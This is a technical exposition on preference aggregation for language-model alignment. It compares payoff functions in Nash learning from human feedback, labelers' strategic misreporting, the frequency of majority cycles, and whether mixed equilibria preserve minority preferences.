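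The argument works because the raw payoff is an average over people. The step payoff discards the sizes of the majorities, and Brandl, Brandt and Stricker show how this can go wrong in an example with five voters and nine responses. The majorities are so symmetric that the step payoff gives each response a probability of one ninth. But the responses include a better group of three and a worse group of three, and every voter ranks each member of the worse group directly below a different member of the better group. Every voter would gain if the model moved all the probability from the worse group to the better one.

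Brandl, Brandt and Stricker also prove that, among payoffs that never decrease as the winner's lead in votes grows, only the raw payoff is efficient for every number of voters and responses. The theorem does not quite cover the log-odds payoff, because that payoff depends on the share of votes and not on the lead alone. In their simulations, the step payoff never produced an inefficient mixture, so efficiency is a weaker practical reason to choose the raw payoff than it appears from the theorem.

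A more practical problem is that the step payoff ignores the size of a majority. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker describe 100 voters who rank three options: 49 rank them c, a, b, 48 rank them a, b, c, and 3 rank them b, c, a. The majorities form a cycle, so the step payoff gives b a probability of one third, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer a to b. A model that always gave a would be preferred to this mixture 65 percent of the time. The raw payoff gives c 94 percent, b 4 percent and a 2 percent. b is still more likely than a, because each option's probability depends on the margin between the other two.

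### Misreporting and randomness

This insensitivity also makes the step payoff harder to manipulate. In the 20/40/35/5 population, suppose the 5 percent who rank the responses y₃, y₂, y₁ claim to rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. The majority for y₁ over y₂ rises from 55 to 60 percent. Under the raw payoff, the mixture of y₁, y₂ and y₃ changes from 22, 67 and 11 percent to 20, 60 and 20 percent, so their favourite, y₃, becomes almost twice as likely and their least favourite, y₁, becomes less likely. The lie helps them in the same way under the log-odds payoff, raising y₃ from 10 to 18 percent. Under the step payoff, the lie changes nothing because no majority switches sides.

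The step payoff is not immune, however. Suppose three labelers rank four responses as follows:

| Labeler | True ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | y₁, y₄, y₃, y₂ |
| Ben | y₃, y₂, y₁, y₄ |
| Carla | y₂, y₄, y₁, y₃ |

Each majority is 2 to 1, so all balanced payoffs give the same mixture, one third each for y₁, y₂ and y₃. If Carla claims to prefer y₃ to y₁, the mixture becomes one third each for y₂, y₃ and y₄, which replaces her third choice, y₁, with her second, y₄. The example is from Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, with the options and voters renamed.

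When a Condorcet winner exists, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the payoff. The raw payoff can be manipulated whenever every response loses to some other response and every possible ranking has at least one supporter. The proof extends to any strictly increasing payoff. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that a designer can avoid this problem with an efficient rule that treats everyone alike only by picking one person at random and giving that person's favourite response.

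Labelers who know nothing about other people's rankings cannot easily exploit any of this, because the most useful lie depends on the direction of the cycle. The danger is greater if the feedback comes from the public and an organised group can coordinate its votes.

The step payoff also randomises more than the raw payoff. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated electorates with 501 voters and 21 options, treating every possible composition of the electorate as equally likely. Under the step payoff, the mixture contained 3.18 options on average, and five or more in 31.4 percent of cases. Under the raw payoff, it contained 2.87 on average, and five or more in 21.3 percent of cases. The raw payoff also spread the probability less evenly over the options it used, which fits the weight rule that unequal majorities lead to unequal probabilities.

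### What the payoff does for average usefulness

The choice of payoff also affects average usefulness, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) used to compare the game with RLHF. The paper assumes that person i gets usefulness rᵢ(y) between 0 and 1 from response y, and prefers y to y' with probability σ(η(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y'))), where η again measures how reliable people's choices are. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average usefulness any policy could reach to the average usefulness of the method's policy. For RLHF without a KL term, Halpern and colleagues report that distortion grows at most in proportion to η².

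A short calculation gives the earlier bound of about η/2 for the raw game. Let y* be the response with the highest average usefulness. For one person, let u be the usefulness of y* and v the usefulness of the response the model gives. Then

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≥ αu − (η/4)v, where α = σ(η) − 1/2.

If u is at least v, the left side lies on or above the straight line α(u − v), because the logistic curve flattens as u − v grows. Since α is at most η/4, α(u − v) is at least as large as the right side. If u is less than v, the left side is at least (η/4)(u − v), because the curve's slope never exceeds η/4, and this bound is also at least as large as the right side.

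Now average both sides over all people and over the responses the model gives. The left side becomes P(y* ≻ π) − 1/2, which is at most zero because nothing beats a Nash solution of the raw game. So α times the average usefulness of y* is at most η/4 times the average usefulness of the model, and

distortion ≤ (η/4)/α.

When η is large, α is close to 1/2 and the bound is close to η/2. For η = 5, the bound is 2.5, so the best policy could be at most 2.5 times as useful on average as the model.

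Like the proof of efficiency, this proof needs the raw payoff because only that payoff turns an average over people directly into the payoff of the game. When a Condorcet winner exists, all balanced payoffs choose it, so the bound covers them all. In a cycle, the proof fails if y* beats the mixture. The log-odds mixture in the 20/40/35/5 population comes close to being unbeaten, since no response beats it with more than 50.5 percent. The step mixture in the example with 100 voters is much further from this, since a response beats it with 65 percent.

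Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang extend the result to training with a KL term, according to Halpern and colleagues. They compare the trained policy with the most useful policy that is at least as close to the reference model. The guarantee is the same for every reference model and every strength of the KL term.

### Errors near a tie

Some payoffs amplify errors in the estimated preferences more than others. If N people judge a pair and a true share t of them would choose the winner, the standard error of the estimated share is √(t(1−t)/N). The log-odds curve has slope 1/(t(1−t)), so the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 1/√(N·t(1−t)). With 1,000 judgments per pair, the errors relative to the gain from a win are:

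| True share | Error of the raw gain | Error of the log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 31% | 32% |
| 80% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 14% |

Close contests are the main source of error under both payoffs. Under the step payoff, a sampling error has no effect unless it reverses a majority. With 101 judgments per pair, the 55 percent contest shows the wrong majority about 16 percent of the time. If only that contest reverses, y₂ appears to be the Condorcet winner, and every balanced payoff selects it with probability 1.

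The payoffs differ in how abruptly the mixture changes to a single answer. As the majority for y₁ over y₂ shrinks towards 50 percent, the raw mixture approaches 25 percent y₁ and 75 percent y₂, then jumps to 100 percent y₂ when the majority reverses. With log-odds, the share of y₂ jumps from 77 to 100 percent. With the step payoff, it stays at one third until the reversal and then jumps to 100 percent. The step payoff therefore gives the most stable answer when all majorities are clear and the least stable when one is nearly even.

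A small change in who answers can have the same effect as a sampling error. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of users and three options. In the English-speaking group, option 1 beats options 2 and 3, and option 2 beats option 3. The Spanish-speaking group differs only in that option 3 beats option 1, which creates a cycle. Each majority within a group is 80 percent. If 49 percent of users speak English, the raw payoff gives options 1 and 3 a probability of about 49.5 percent each. If 51 percent do, option 1 gets all the probability.

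They also tested the raw-margin lottery on votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare language models. The options here were whole models instead of single responses. The lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points higher on the votes used to compute it than on votes held back for testing. A version that optimises the worst result across the language groups reduced the gap to about 2 points. They tested no other payoffs, but the jump in the example would affect those too.

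### Errors near unanimity

The log-odds payoff has no upper limit, so it is hard to estimate when people nearly all agree. If 99.9 percent of people prefer y to y', a sample of 1,000 judgments contains no dissent about 37 percent of the time. The estimated log-odds are then infinite, while the estimate of the raw payoff is off by only 0.001.

A neural preference model may avoid exact zeros and ones, but its outputs can still break the limit that consistent rankings place on a cycle. Suppose it outputs 90 percent for y₁ over y₂, 90 percent for y₂ over y₃ and 99 percent for y₃ over y₁. Raising the last output to 99.9 percent increases the probability of y₂ from 51 to 61 percent under the log-odds payoff, but only from 38.0 to 38.4 percent under the raw payoff.

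Azar and colleagues had a related concern about training methods that do not use a game. According to Shi and colleagues, Azar's group argued that RLHF and direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, are prone to overfitting, and chose the raw payoff to avoid it.

The game with a KL term shows how such overfitting can arise. Suppose there are two responses, and y beats y' with a gain of g over a tie. Giving y instead of y' improves the payoff by g whatever the opponent does. At equilibrium, the model's odds of giving y are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(g/τ). If the payoff is the raw preference probability, g is at most 1/2, so with τ = 1 the factor is at most 1.65. The factor has no upper limit if the payoff is the log-odds, because g can then be arbitrarily large.

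Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer y, and that the developer asks three of them. There is a 22 percent chance that all three choose y. If they do, and the developer uses the recorded share directly, the log-odds gain is infinite, and the trained model never gives y', however large τ is and whatever probability the reference model gives y'. Estimates pooled over many prompts are less extreme, but the developer then relies on the preference model to prevent the problem.

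Capping the log-odds removes the infinity but changes the payoff. Unlike the raw payoff, it also requires choosing a cap. With a cap of 5, all majorities above 99.3 percent get the same payoff. With a cap of 1, all majorities above 73 percent do, and the probability of y₂ in the 20/40/35/5 population falls from 70 to 62 percent. With a cap below 0.2, all three wins in that population get the same payoff, so the result is the same as under the step payoff.

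### What the experiments can distinguish

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends the raw game for its voting-theory properties and tests it on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers prompted the model to name a favourite colour out of red, green and blue. For each artificial population, they generated 2,048 comparisons. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with a self-play method designed to find the raw game's equilibrium.

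In the five-labeler population from the earlier section, where blue is the Condorcet winner and red has the highest Borda score, RLHF produced red almost every time and self-play produced blue. When the researchers removed green, which nobody ranks first, RLHF switched to blue and self-play still produced blue. In a population with three equal groups and a majority cycle, self-play produced each colour about 33 percent of the time, while RLHF settled on green, although nothing in the population favours it.

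These results support using the game over RLHF, at least for three one-word answers, but they don't favour the raw payoff over other balanced payoffs, because in theory all balanced payoffs give the same answers here. Each must return the Condorcet winner when there is one, and in a perfectly symmetric cycle each gives every colour a probability of one third.

Data from the 20/40/35/5 population could distinguish the raw payoff from the step payoff, since y₂ gets 67 percent under raw and 33 percent under step. Distinguishing raw from log-odds would take much more data. With 2,048 comparisons, or about 680 per pair, the estimate for the 55 percent contest has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. An error of that size could put the raw payoff's probability for y₂ anywhere from 64 to 70 percent, and that range is wider than the three-point gap between raw and log-odds.

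## How often is there no Condorcet winner?

Balanced payoffs give different answers only on prompts without a Condorcet winner, because the model mixes answers only on those prompts. How common they are depends on how people's rankings vary, so the theory starts from models of random rankings.

The simplest model of random preferences is the impartial culture, in which each labeler independently picks one of the n! rankings of n responses with equal probability. Three labelers can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways. Twelve of these produce a majority cycle, so a Condorcet winner exists 94.4 percent of the time.

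In the Luce model, some responses can be better than others, and each has a positive weight λ. A labeler picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next response from the remaining ones in the same way, and so on. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ have weights 3, 2 and 1, the ranking y₁, y₂, y₃ has probability 3/6 · 2/3 = 1/3. When all the weights are equal, the model is the same as the impartial culture.

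Liu and colleagues study both models with a fixed number m of labelers and a growing number n of responses. In their theorems, a majority means a majority of the m labelers, not of the public.

### Cycles become almost certain

With at least three labelers, the probability of a majority cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. For the Luce model, the weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds as n grows, and the constants depend on those bounds and on m.

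We can see where the exponential comes from by dividing the responses into groups of three. A labeler's ordering of one group is independent of their ordering of another, so each group is a separate chance for a cycle. Under the impartial culture with three labelers, each group forms a cycle with probability 12/216 = 1/18. The chance that none of 100 groups does is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 percent, so 300 responses contain a cycle at least 99.7 percent of the time.

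With four labelers, a majority cycle requires at least four responses. A majority of four labelers is at least three, or 75 percent, so the three majorities in a cycle of three responses would add up to at least 225 percent. If each labeler ranks the responses consistently, the total can be at most 200 percent, because each ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle.

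If majority preferences form a cycle, no score can agree with every majority. But the cycle does not make the model mix if some other response beats every response in it, so the relevant probability for mixing is the probability that a Condorcet winner exists.

### The chance of a winner falls more slowly

Liu and colleagues prove that, with at least three labelers and bounded weights, this probability falls as

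n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors. Here ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The last column of the table ignores the logarithms.

| Labelers m | Exponent of n | Drop in the chance of a winner when n grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/2 | by a factor of 10 |
| 5 | −2/3 | by a factor of 22 |
| 7 | −3/4 | by a factor of 32 |
| Any even number from 4 | −1 | by a factor of 100 |

Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968 that under the impartial culture the chance of a winner tends to zero as the number of responses grows, and DeMeyer and Plott later made the same conjecture. May proved it in 1971 and found the exact rate for three labelers. With three labelers and a large number n of responses, the chance is about 2.78/√n, which is 28 percent for 100 responses and 2.8 percent for 10,000. Sauermann found the rate for every odd number of labelers in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022).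 Liu and colleagues used a different method of proof to extend the rate to unequal weights, up to logarithmic factors.

Sauermann shows that a Condorcet winner is least likely when everyone's ranking follows the same circle of responses and only the starting point is random, not under the impartial culture, as some earlier authors had suggested. The three groups in the film example are such a population with n = 3. With three labelers and 100 responses, the chance of a winner is 3 percent. Yet 99 percent of people in that population prefer each response to the next one in the circle, so a winner can be missing even when people agree strongly on many of the pairs.

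### Where the exponent comes from

The proof by Liu and colleagues replaces the step-by-step choice with random scores. Each labeler draws a score for every response from an exponential distribution whose rate λ is the response's weight, so responses with larger weights tend to get lower scores. Ranking the responses from lowest to highest score gives exactly the Luce model. Once y₁'s scores are fixed, whether each rival ranks above or below y₁ is independent of the other rivals, which makes the probabilities much easier to calculate.

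Let l = ⌈m/2⌉. The response y₁ is not the Condorcet winner if some rival is ahead of it in at least l of the m rankings. Suppose that in each ranking, about a fraction q of the responses are ahead of y₁. A given rival is then ahead of y₁ in l particular rankings with probability about qˡ, so there are about n·qˡ such rivals. For there to be no such rival, q can be at most about n^(−1/l).

Up to constant factors, y₁ is that close to the top of one ranking with probability n^(−1/l), and of all m rankings with probability n^(−m/l). There can be only one winner, so the probability that one exists is the sum of the chances of all n responses, n · n^(−m/l), which is the stated rate. With three labelers and 10,000 responses, for example, a winner must typically be in about the top 1 percent of all three rankings. Bounded weights change the constants but not the exponent. The full proof also covers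 responses whose positions differ widely between labelers, which introduces its logarithmic factors.

The argument also shows that the exponent for even panels overstates how often the model mixes. A single tie stops a response from being a Condorcet winner, but always giving that response is still a solution if no rival beats it. With four labelers, a rival needs three of them to beat y₁, so l = 3 instead of 2. The chance that some response is unbeaten then falls more slowly, as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1).

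Liu and colleagues checked their rate with a million simulated panels per setting, using three to six labelers and 100 to 400 responses. How often y₁ won matched n^(−m/l). They gave y₁ at most 1.65 times the weight of every other response, so the simulations cover only mild departures from the impartial culture.

The chance of a winner still tends to zero if a minority of k labelers have arbitrary rankings, as long as these are independent of the others' rankings and m − k is greater than l. With seven labelers, two can have arbitrary rankings, and the bound on the chance of a winner then falls as n^(−1/4), up to logarithms. There must be some limit on k, because a majority of labelers with the same favourite always produces a winner.

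If there is no Condorcet winner, the Smith set may be very large. Liu and colleagues conjecture that it almost always contains every response when the panel is fixed and there are many responses. The equilibrium can still leave many of them out, as in the earlier cycle of four.

### Small panels and whole populations

In the Luce model, a random person prefers yᵢ to yⱼ with probability

λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ).

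This is the BTL model with log λ as the score, so the population's preferences contain no cycles. If one response has the largest weight, it is the population's Condorcet winner. RLHF's assumption about preferences holds exactly here, and the cycles in the theorems arise only because a small panel is an imperfect sample of the population.

Suppose one response has ten times the weight of each of its 10,000 rivals, so that 91 percent of the population prefers it to any given rival. With a panel of three labelers, it beats all the rivals only about 0.2 percent of the time, because with so many rivals, at least one is almost always ranked above it by two of the three labelers. With 101 labelers, it beats all the rivals almost every time.

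Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when m and n grow together. For a population with a clear favourite, a standard bound gives an answer. If the favourite beats every rival with a share of at least 1/2 + Δ, the chance that a panel of m labelers fails to make it the winner is at most

(n − 1) · e^(−2mΔ²).

The panel therefore only has to grow faster than log(n)/(2Δ²). If the favourite gets at least 60 percent against each of 10,000 rivals, the chance of failure with 700 labelers is below 1 percent.

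If all the weights are equal, the answer is the opposite, because every pair ties in the population and chance decides each majority, however large the panel is. Pittel (2025) proves in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* that under the impartial culture the chance of a winner still tends to zero when m and n both grow and m is much larger than n⁴. Whether a weaker condition on m is enough is an open question.

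Many sets of responses probably lie between these cases and contain several good answers of almost equal quality. Suppose 100 responses have weights spread evenly from 1 to 2. The best is the population's Condorcet winner, but it wins only 50.1 percent of judgments against the second best. A developer would need more than 400,000 judgments on that pair to be 95 percent sure of seeing the right majority. The theorem about small panels is a fair warning for such a prompt, but it predicts a failure to find the winner, not the absence of one. If the preference model learned the true shares, the game would return a single response.

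The theorem also assumes a small panel that ranks a very large number of responses, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelers usually rank only a few. With few responses, a Condorcet winner usually exists even under the impartial culture. In a large electorate, there is one 91 percent of the time with three options and at least 63 percent of the time with seven, a figure that Brandl and colleagues take from Fishburn. For three options, *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) finds that electorates with an odd number of voters come close to the 91 percent limit even when they are small, while those with an even number start well below it.

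### Cycles that a larger panel does not remove

A cycle can exist in the population itself if people fall into groups with systematically different preferences. Suppose each of the three groups in the film example follows its own Luce model, with weights of 9, 3 and 1 for its first, second and third choices. The share who prefer the comedy to the thriller is 75 percent in the first group, 10 percent in the second and 75 percent in the third, for an average of 53.3 percent. By symmetry, the other two majorities in the cycle are the same size. The population therefore has a cycle even though no group does, and a larger panel makes it more certain that there is no winner.

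How often real populations have no Condorcet winner is an empirical question. As a rough baseline, Liu and colleagues treated every division of a population among the six rankings of three responses as equally likely and found a cycle in about 6 percent of cases. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters and a spatial model from political science, in which a winner existed 98 percent of the time with three options and 59 percent of the time with 50. They call the impartial culture, a model in which each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, highly unrealistic and cite an argument by Regenwetter and colleagues that it significantly underestimates how often winners exist.

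### Elections

Political scientists have looked for majority cycles in real electorates for decades. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found the first documented cycle in a large electorate, using a poll that asked Danish voters to compare candidates for prime minister in pairs. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the paradox's practical importance was still unsettled.

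In the largest study since then, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. They had reported one exception in an earlier working paper on the same polls. If the polls were independent, finding no cycles in 253 of them would mean the true rate is probably below about 1.2 percent, but polls from the same country are not fully independent.

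Elections resemble a prompt with a few clearly different answers and a large population. Voters may also see parties as lying roughly on a line from left to right. If each voter prefers parties closer to their own position on that line, there is always a Condorcet winner, apart from ties. A language model can produce thousands of responses that vary in length, tone, content and accuracy, and these may not all fit on one line. The polls are good evidence against the impartial culture as a model of political opinion, but they don't establish that cycles are rare among responses.

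### People comparing language models

Votes on model outputs are closer to the data that NLHF uses. Khalaf and colleagues computed a maximal lottery from 37,109 LMArena votes cast between April and July 2025, after restricting the data to 23 models and four prompt languages. The lottery for the pooled votes gives all the probability to one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model beats it by majority. The pooled votes have no cycle at the top, though many of the majorities are uncertain because each pair of models has only about 150 votes on average.

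For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement between language groups, two randomly drawn groups favour opposite models 42 to 47 percent of the time. Much of this could be chance, because some groups have few votes. For the pair with the highest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, the data contain 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. English prompts account for 71 percent of all votes, so English-speaking users largely determine the pooled winner.

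The greater difficulty is that these votes compare whole models over many prompts, whereas NLHF needs an equilibrium for each prompt. A model can win overall even if preferences among the responses form cycles on many individual prompts. Suppose models A, B and C answer two prompts equally often. On the first prompt, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 60 percent of the votes. On the second, A beats both others with 80 percent. A then wins overall, with 70 percent against B and 60 percent against C. Averaging can also produce a cycle even when every prompt has a winner.

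To measure how often a prompt lacks a Condorcet winner, researchers would need many people to judge the same three or more responses to it. Datasets with only two responses per prompt cannot show a cycle, however many annotators judge each pair. The LMArena results and the election polls therefore don't give a rate for cycles among responses.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of people to compare responses, and the evidence for inconsistent preferences is much stronger for models than for people. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items on each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.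 To separate real inconsistency from the effects of wording and position, the researchers showed each model every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

Chawla and colleagues test for strong stochastic transitivity. If a judge usually prefers A to B and B to C, this condition requires it to prefer A to C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Every preference model that gives each item one score and adds independent, identically distributed noise meets the condition. The judges violated it by more than sampling error could explain in nearly all combinations of judge model and task. When the prompt and the order were held fixed, the excess was significant in every combination.

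A judge can violate this condition without producing a majority cycle. A judge that prefers A to B 70 percent of the time, B to C 70 percent and A to C 60 percent violates it, but A still beats both others. The study does contain majority cycles. In one, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues do not report how often such cycles occur or how often no item beats all the others.

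Their explanation is similar to the example of the population with three groups. They fit each judge's choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings, which often predicts held-out pairs better than a single ranking. The same method applied to human answers about the runaway car gives three rankings, which account for 59, 26 and 15 percent of the comparisons. This division does not by itself imply a cycle, because if 59 percent of people shared exactly the same ranking, their favourite would be the Condorcet winner.

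When a judge has several rankings, they may not all be reasonable opinions. One of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings placed Denver third among the 50 cities by population, and another placed it 41st. Of the sets of three cities that included Denver, 13.8 percent violated the condition, compared with 5.7 percent over all the cities. City populations have a single correct order, so any cycle among them is the judge's error. A policy trained on such a judge could mix several answers to a factual question even if every person asked would prefer the same one.

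## Does a mixed equilibrium preserve minority preferences?

Liu and colleagues conclude from their theorems that NLHF can preserve minority preferences without an added term that rewards diversity. Their argument has four steps.

1. A model that always gives the same response to a prompt suppresses the preferences of everyone who wanted a different one. This matters most when the prompt asks for an opinion and not a fact.
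2. With the raw payoff, NLHF settles on a single response only if there is a Condorcet winner.
3. When there are many possible responses, a Condorcet winner is unlikely.
4. The trained model therefore usually gives several responses, which preserves the diversity of opinion.

According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), Munos and colleagues also argued that the equilibrium can be more diverse than the output of reward-based methods.

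The film cycle is the strongest example for this argument. Each of the three groups is a minority, and the model recommends each group's favourite a third of the time. A model that always recommended the comedy would give one group its first choice every time and another group its last choice.

Step 2 is a theorem, as long as no two responses tie. Step 3 is less certain for real prompts, because it rests on small panels that rank a very large number of responses. Step 4 would be doubtful even if no prompt had a Condorcet winner, because the theorem doesn't establish whose favourites a mixed solution contains.

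### A majority favourite takes everything

Suppose 51 percent of people prefer y₁ to y₂ and the other 49 percent prefer y₂. The trained model always gives y₁, so 49 percent of people never get the answer they prefer. Condorcet consistency requires this, so switching to another Condorcet-consistent payoff makes no difference. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this happens however small the majority's lead is, and that RLHF without a KL term also always gives y₁.

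A Condorcet winner can be a response that nobody ranks first. Suppose three equal groups have different favourites, and all of them rank the same fourth response second. Two thirds of people prefer that response to each favourite, so the model always gives it. Many people would call this a good compromise rather than the suppression of three minorities.

Whether a mixed equilibrium preserves minority preferences depends on what "preserve" means. It could mean that the model sometimes gives the minority's favourite answer, that it gives that answer in proportion to the minority's size, or that each person can get an answer that suits them.

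### Does the minority's favourite appear at all?

Even when the model mixes, it can leave out the favourite of almost half the population. Under the raw payoff, the model never recommends the musical from the earlier example, although 49 percent of people rank it first. It recommends the comedy, the thriller and the documentary a third of the time each, and only 17 percent of people rank each of those first. It would give the same mixture if nobody liked the musical.

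In the cycle of four from Liu and colleagues, the equilibrium likewise leaves out y₄ and gives the other three responses a third of the time each. How much this matters depends on the rankings behind the majorities. Both of the following populations produce exactly their preference matrix:

| Share of people | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄ | y₁, y₂, y₄, y₃ |
| 1/3 | y₂, y₃, y₄, y₁ | y₂, y₃, y₄, y₁ |
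| 1/3 | y₄, y₃, y₁, y₂ | y₃, y₄, y₁, y₂ |

In population A, a third of people rank y₄ first, but the model never gives it, and it gives y₃ a third of the time although nobody ranks y₃ first. In population B, nobody ranks y₄ first, and each group gets its favourite a third of the time. The two populations have the same pairwise preferences, so a method that uses only those preferences cannot treat them differently.

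Everyone in both populations ranks y₃ and y₄ next to each other. If y₄ is a rewording of y₃, leaving y₄ out does little harm, even in population A. If the two are different answers, a third of people lose the answer they prefer.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria "may overlook certain preferences" and call for more refined methods. They conjecture that a large Smith set usually contains every response, but a response in the Smith set can still get no probability, as y₄ does here.

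The responses in a mixed equilibrium may also all express the same view. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model can give the same answer in many ways, varying the wording, order or length, and that the number of variants depends partly on how the developer samples them. Suppose a prompt asks whether a city should close its centre to cars, and the model can give one argument in favour, in three wordings, or one argument against. Sixty percent of people prefer every wording of the argument in favour to the argument against, and the other 40 percent prefer the argument against to any of them. If majority preferences among the three wordings form a cycle, those wordings make up the Smith set. The equilibrium then mixes all three, and the model never argues against closing the centre.

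This also weakens step 3. The theorem counts each different text as a separate response, and a model can produce thousands of texts that express only a handful of opinions. If majority preferences among the paraphrases of one answer form a cycle, and no other response beats all of these paraphrases, there is no Condorcet winner.

### Does the minority get a proportional share?

Kim and colleagues group people by their first choice and compare each group's share of the population, w, with the probability π(y) that the model gives the group's favourite response y. They call a method population-proportional if the ratio π(y)/w never falls below some positive number α, which may depend on the population. With α = 1, each favourite gets a probability exactly equal to its group's share. They prove that maximal lotteries and RLHF without a KL term fail this test for every α. The musical is a counterexample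 for maximal lotteries, since it is the favourite of 49% of people but gets probability 0, which makes its ratio 0/0.49 = 0.

Even if every group's favourite appears in the mixture, the favourites' probabilities can be very different from the groups' shares of the population. The next table uses two populations from the comparison of payoffs, one with shares of 20, 40, 35 and 5 percent and the other with 100 voters.

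| Population | Response | First choice of | Probability under the raw payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/40/35/5 | y₁ | 20% | 22% |
| | y₂ | 40% | 67% |
| | y₃ | 40% | 11% |
| 100 voters | a | 48% | 2% |
| | b | 3% | 4% |
| | c | 49% | 94% |

In the first population, the favourites of two equally large groups get probabilities of 67 and 11 percent. In the second, the favourite of 48 voters gets half the probability of the favourite of 3 voters.

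A group's share can also depend on how it ranks the responses it likes less. The 49 voters who favour c rank a above b, and the model gives c 94 percent of the time. If they ranked b above a instead, b would beat a by 52 to 48 and c by 51 to 49, so the model would always give b.

This gives an organised group an incentive to misreport its preferences. If the 49 voters really prefer b to a, they can raise the probability of c from 0 to 94 percent by claiming to prefer a to b. One voter alone could not do this, because b would still beat both rivals. Kim and colleagues propose that, for some fixed γ > 0, a group of size w should never be able to raise its favourite's probability above 1 − γ(1 − w). They prove that maximal lotteries violate this limit for every γ.

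Proportional shares have drawbacks too. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer y₁ and 20 percent prefer y₂. A model that always gives y₁ gives 80 percent of people the answer they prefer, while a model that gives y₁ 80 percent of the time and y₂ 20 percent of the time does so for an average of 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²). With a 51 percent majority, the difference shrinks to about one percentage point. Exact proportionality also rules out a compromise that everyone ranks second, because it counts only first choices.

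### Can each person get an answer that suits them?

A model could serve people with conflicting preferences by offering several answers and letting each person choose. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) analyse a setup where the model draws k responses independently from its policy and the user picks their favourite. The model's win rate against another response y is the probability that a random person likes at least one of the k responses at least as much as y, so drawing y itself counts as a win. The aim is for the win rate against every possible y to approach 100 percent as k grows.

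Drawing more samples does not always improve NLHF's win rate. In the example with a 51 percent majority, the model always gives y₁, so the 49 percent who prefer y₂ never get it, and the win rate against y₂ stays at 51 percent however many samples are drawn. Cai and Zheng use this example with a majority of 1/2 + ε to prove that no number of samples guarantees NLHF a win rate any fixed amount above 50 percent.

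Their example has a Condorcet winner, but mixing does not solve the problem. In the population with the musical, the model can sample the comedy, the thriller and the documentary, but 49 percent of people prefer the musical to all three. The win rate against the musical is again 51 percent, however many samples the model draws.

In the original film cycle, without the musical, the extra samples do help. A person who likes the comedy best is satisfied if at least one sample is the comedy, and the chance of missing it shrinks with every draw. Against each of the three films, the win rate is

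1 − ((2/3)ᵏ + (1/3)ᵏ)/3,

which is 81 percent for two samples and 95 percent for five. The equilibrium works well here because it contains every group's favourite.

### A game with k + 1 players

Cai and Zheng change the game so that a player gains by offering something the others do not. Each of k + 1 players gives one response. A random person looks at all the responses, and a player scores 1 if the person strictly prefers that player's response to every other. If two players give the same response, neither can score, whereas NLHF would give each of them half a point.

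The proof uses the fact that the game treats all players alike and has an equilibrium in which they all use the same policy. Each of the k + 1 responses then has the same chance of being a random person's strict favourite. At most one can be the favourite, so each player scores at most 1/(k+1) on average. At equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another response y, so the chance that a random person prefers y to all k responses from the other players is at most 1/(k+1). So with probability at least k/(k+1), the person likes one or more of those k responses at least as much as y.

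With two responses, we can calculate the policy directly. Let a share t of people prefer y₁, and let each player give it with probability p. A player who gives y₁ scores if the person prefers y₁ and all k others give y₂, which happens with probability t(1−p)ᵏ. A player who gives y₂ scores with probability (1−t)pᵏ. If both responses are in use at equilibrium, they must score equally, so

p/(1−p) = (t/(1−t))^(1/k).

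If 80 percent prefer y₁ and k = 2, the model's odds of giving y₁ rather than y₂ are √(80/20) = 2, so it gives y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third. Both samples are y₁ with probability 4/9 and y₂ with probability 1/9. Against y₂, the model fails only when a person prefers y₂ and both samples are y₁, which happens with probability 0.2 · 4/9, or 8.9 percent. Against y₁, it fails with probability 0.8 · 1/9, which is also 8.9 percent. Its win rate is therefore at least 91.1 percent, compared with 80 percent for NLHF.

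The next table gives the lowest win rate against any single response for this and other cases.

| Population | Samples k | NLHF | Game with k + 1 players | General guarantee k/(k+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% against 20% | 2 | 80% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| 51% against 49% | 2 | 51% | 87.5% | 66.7% |
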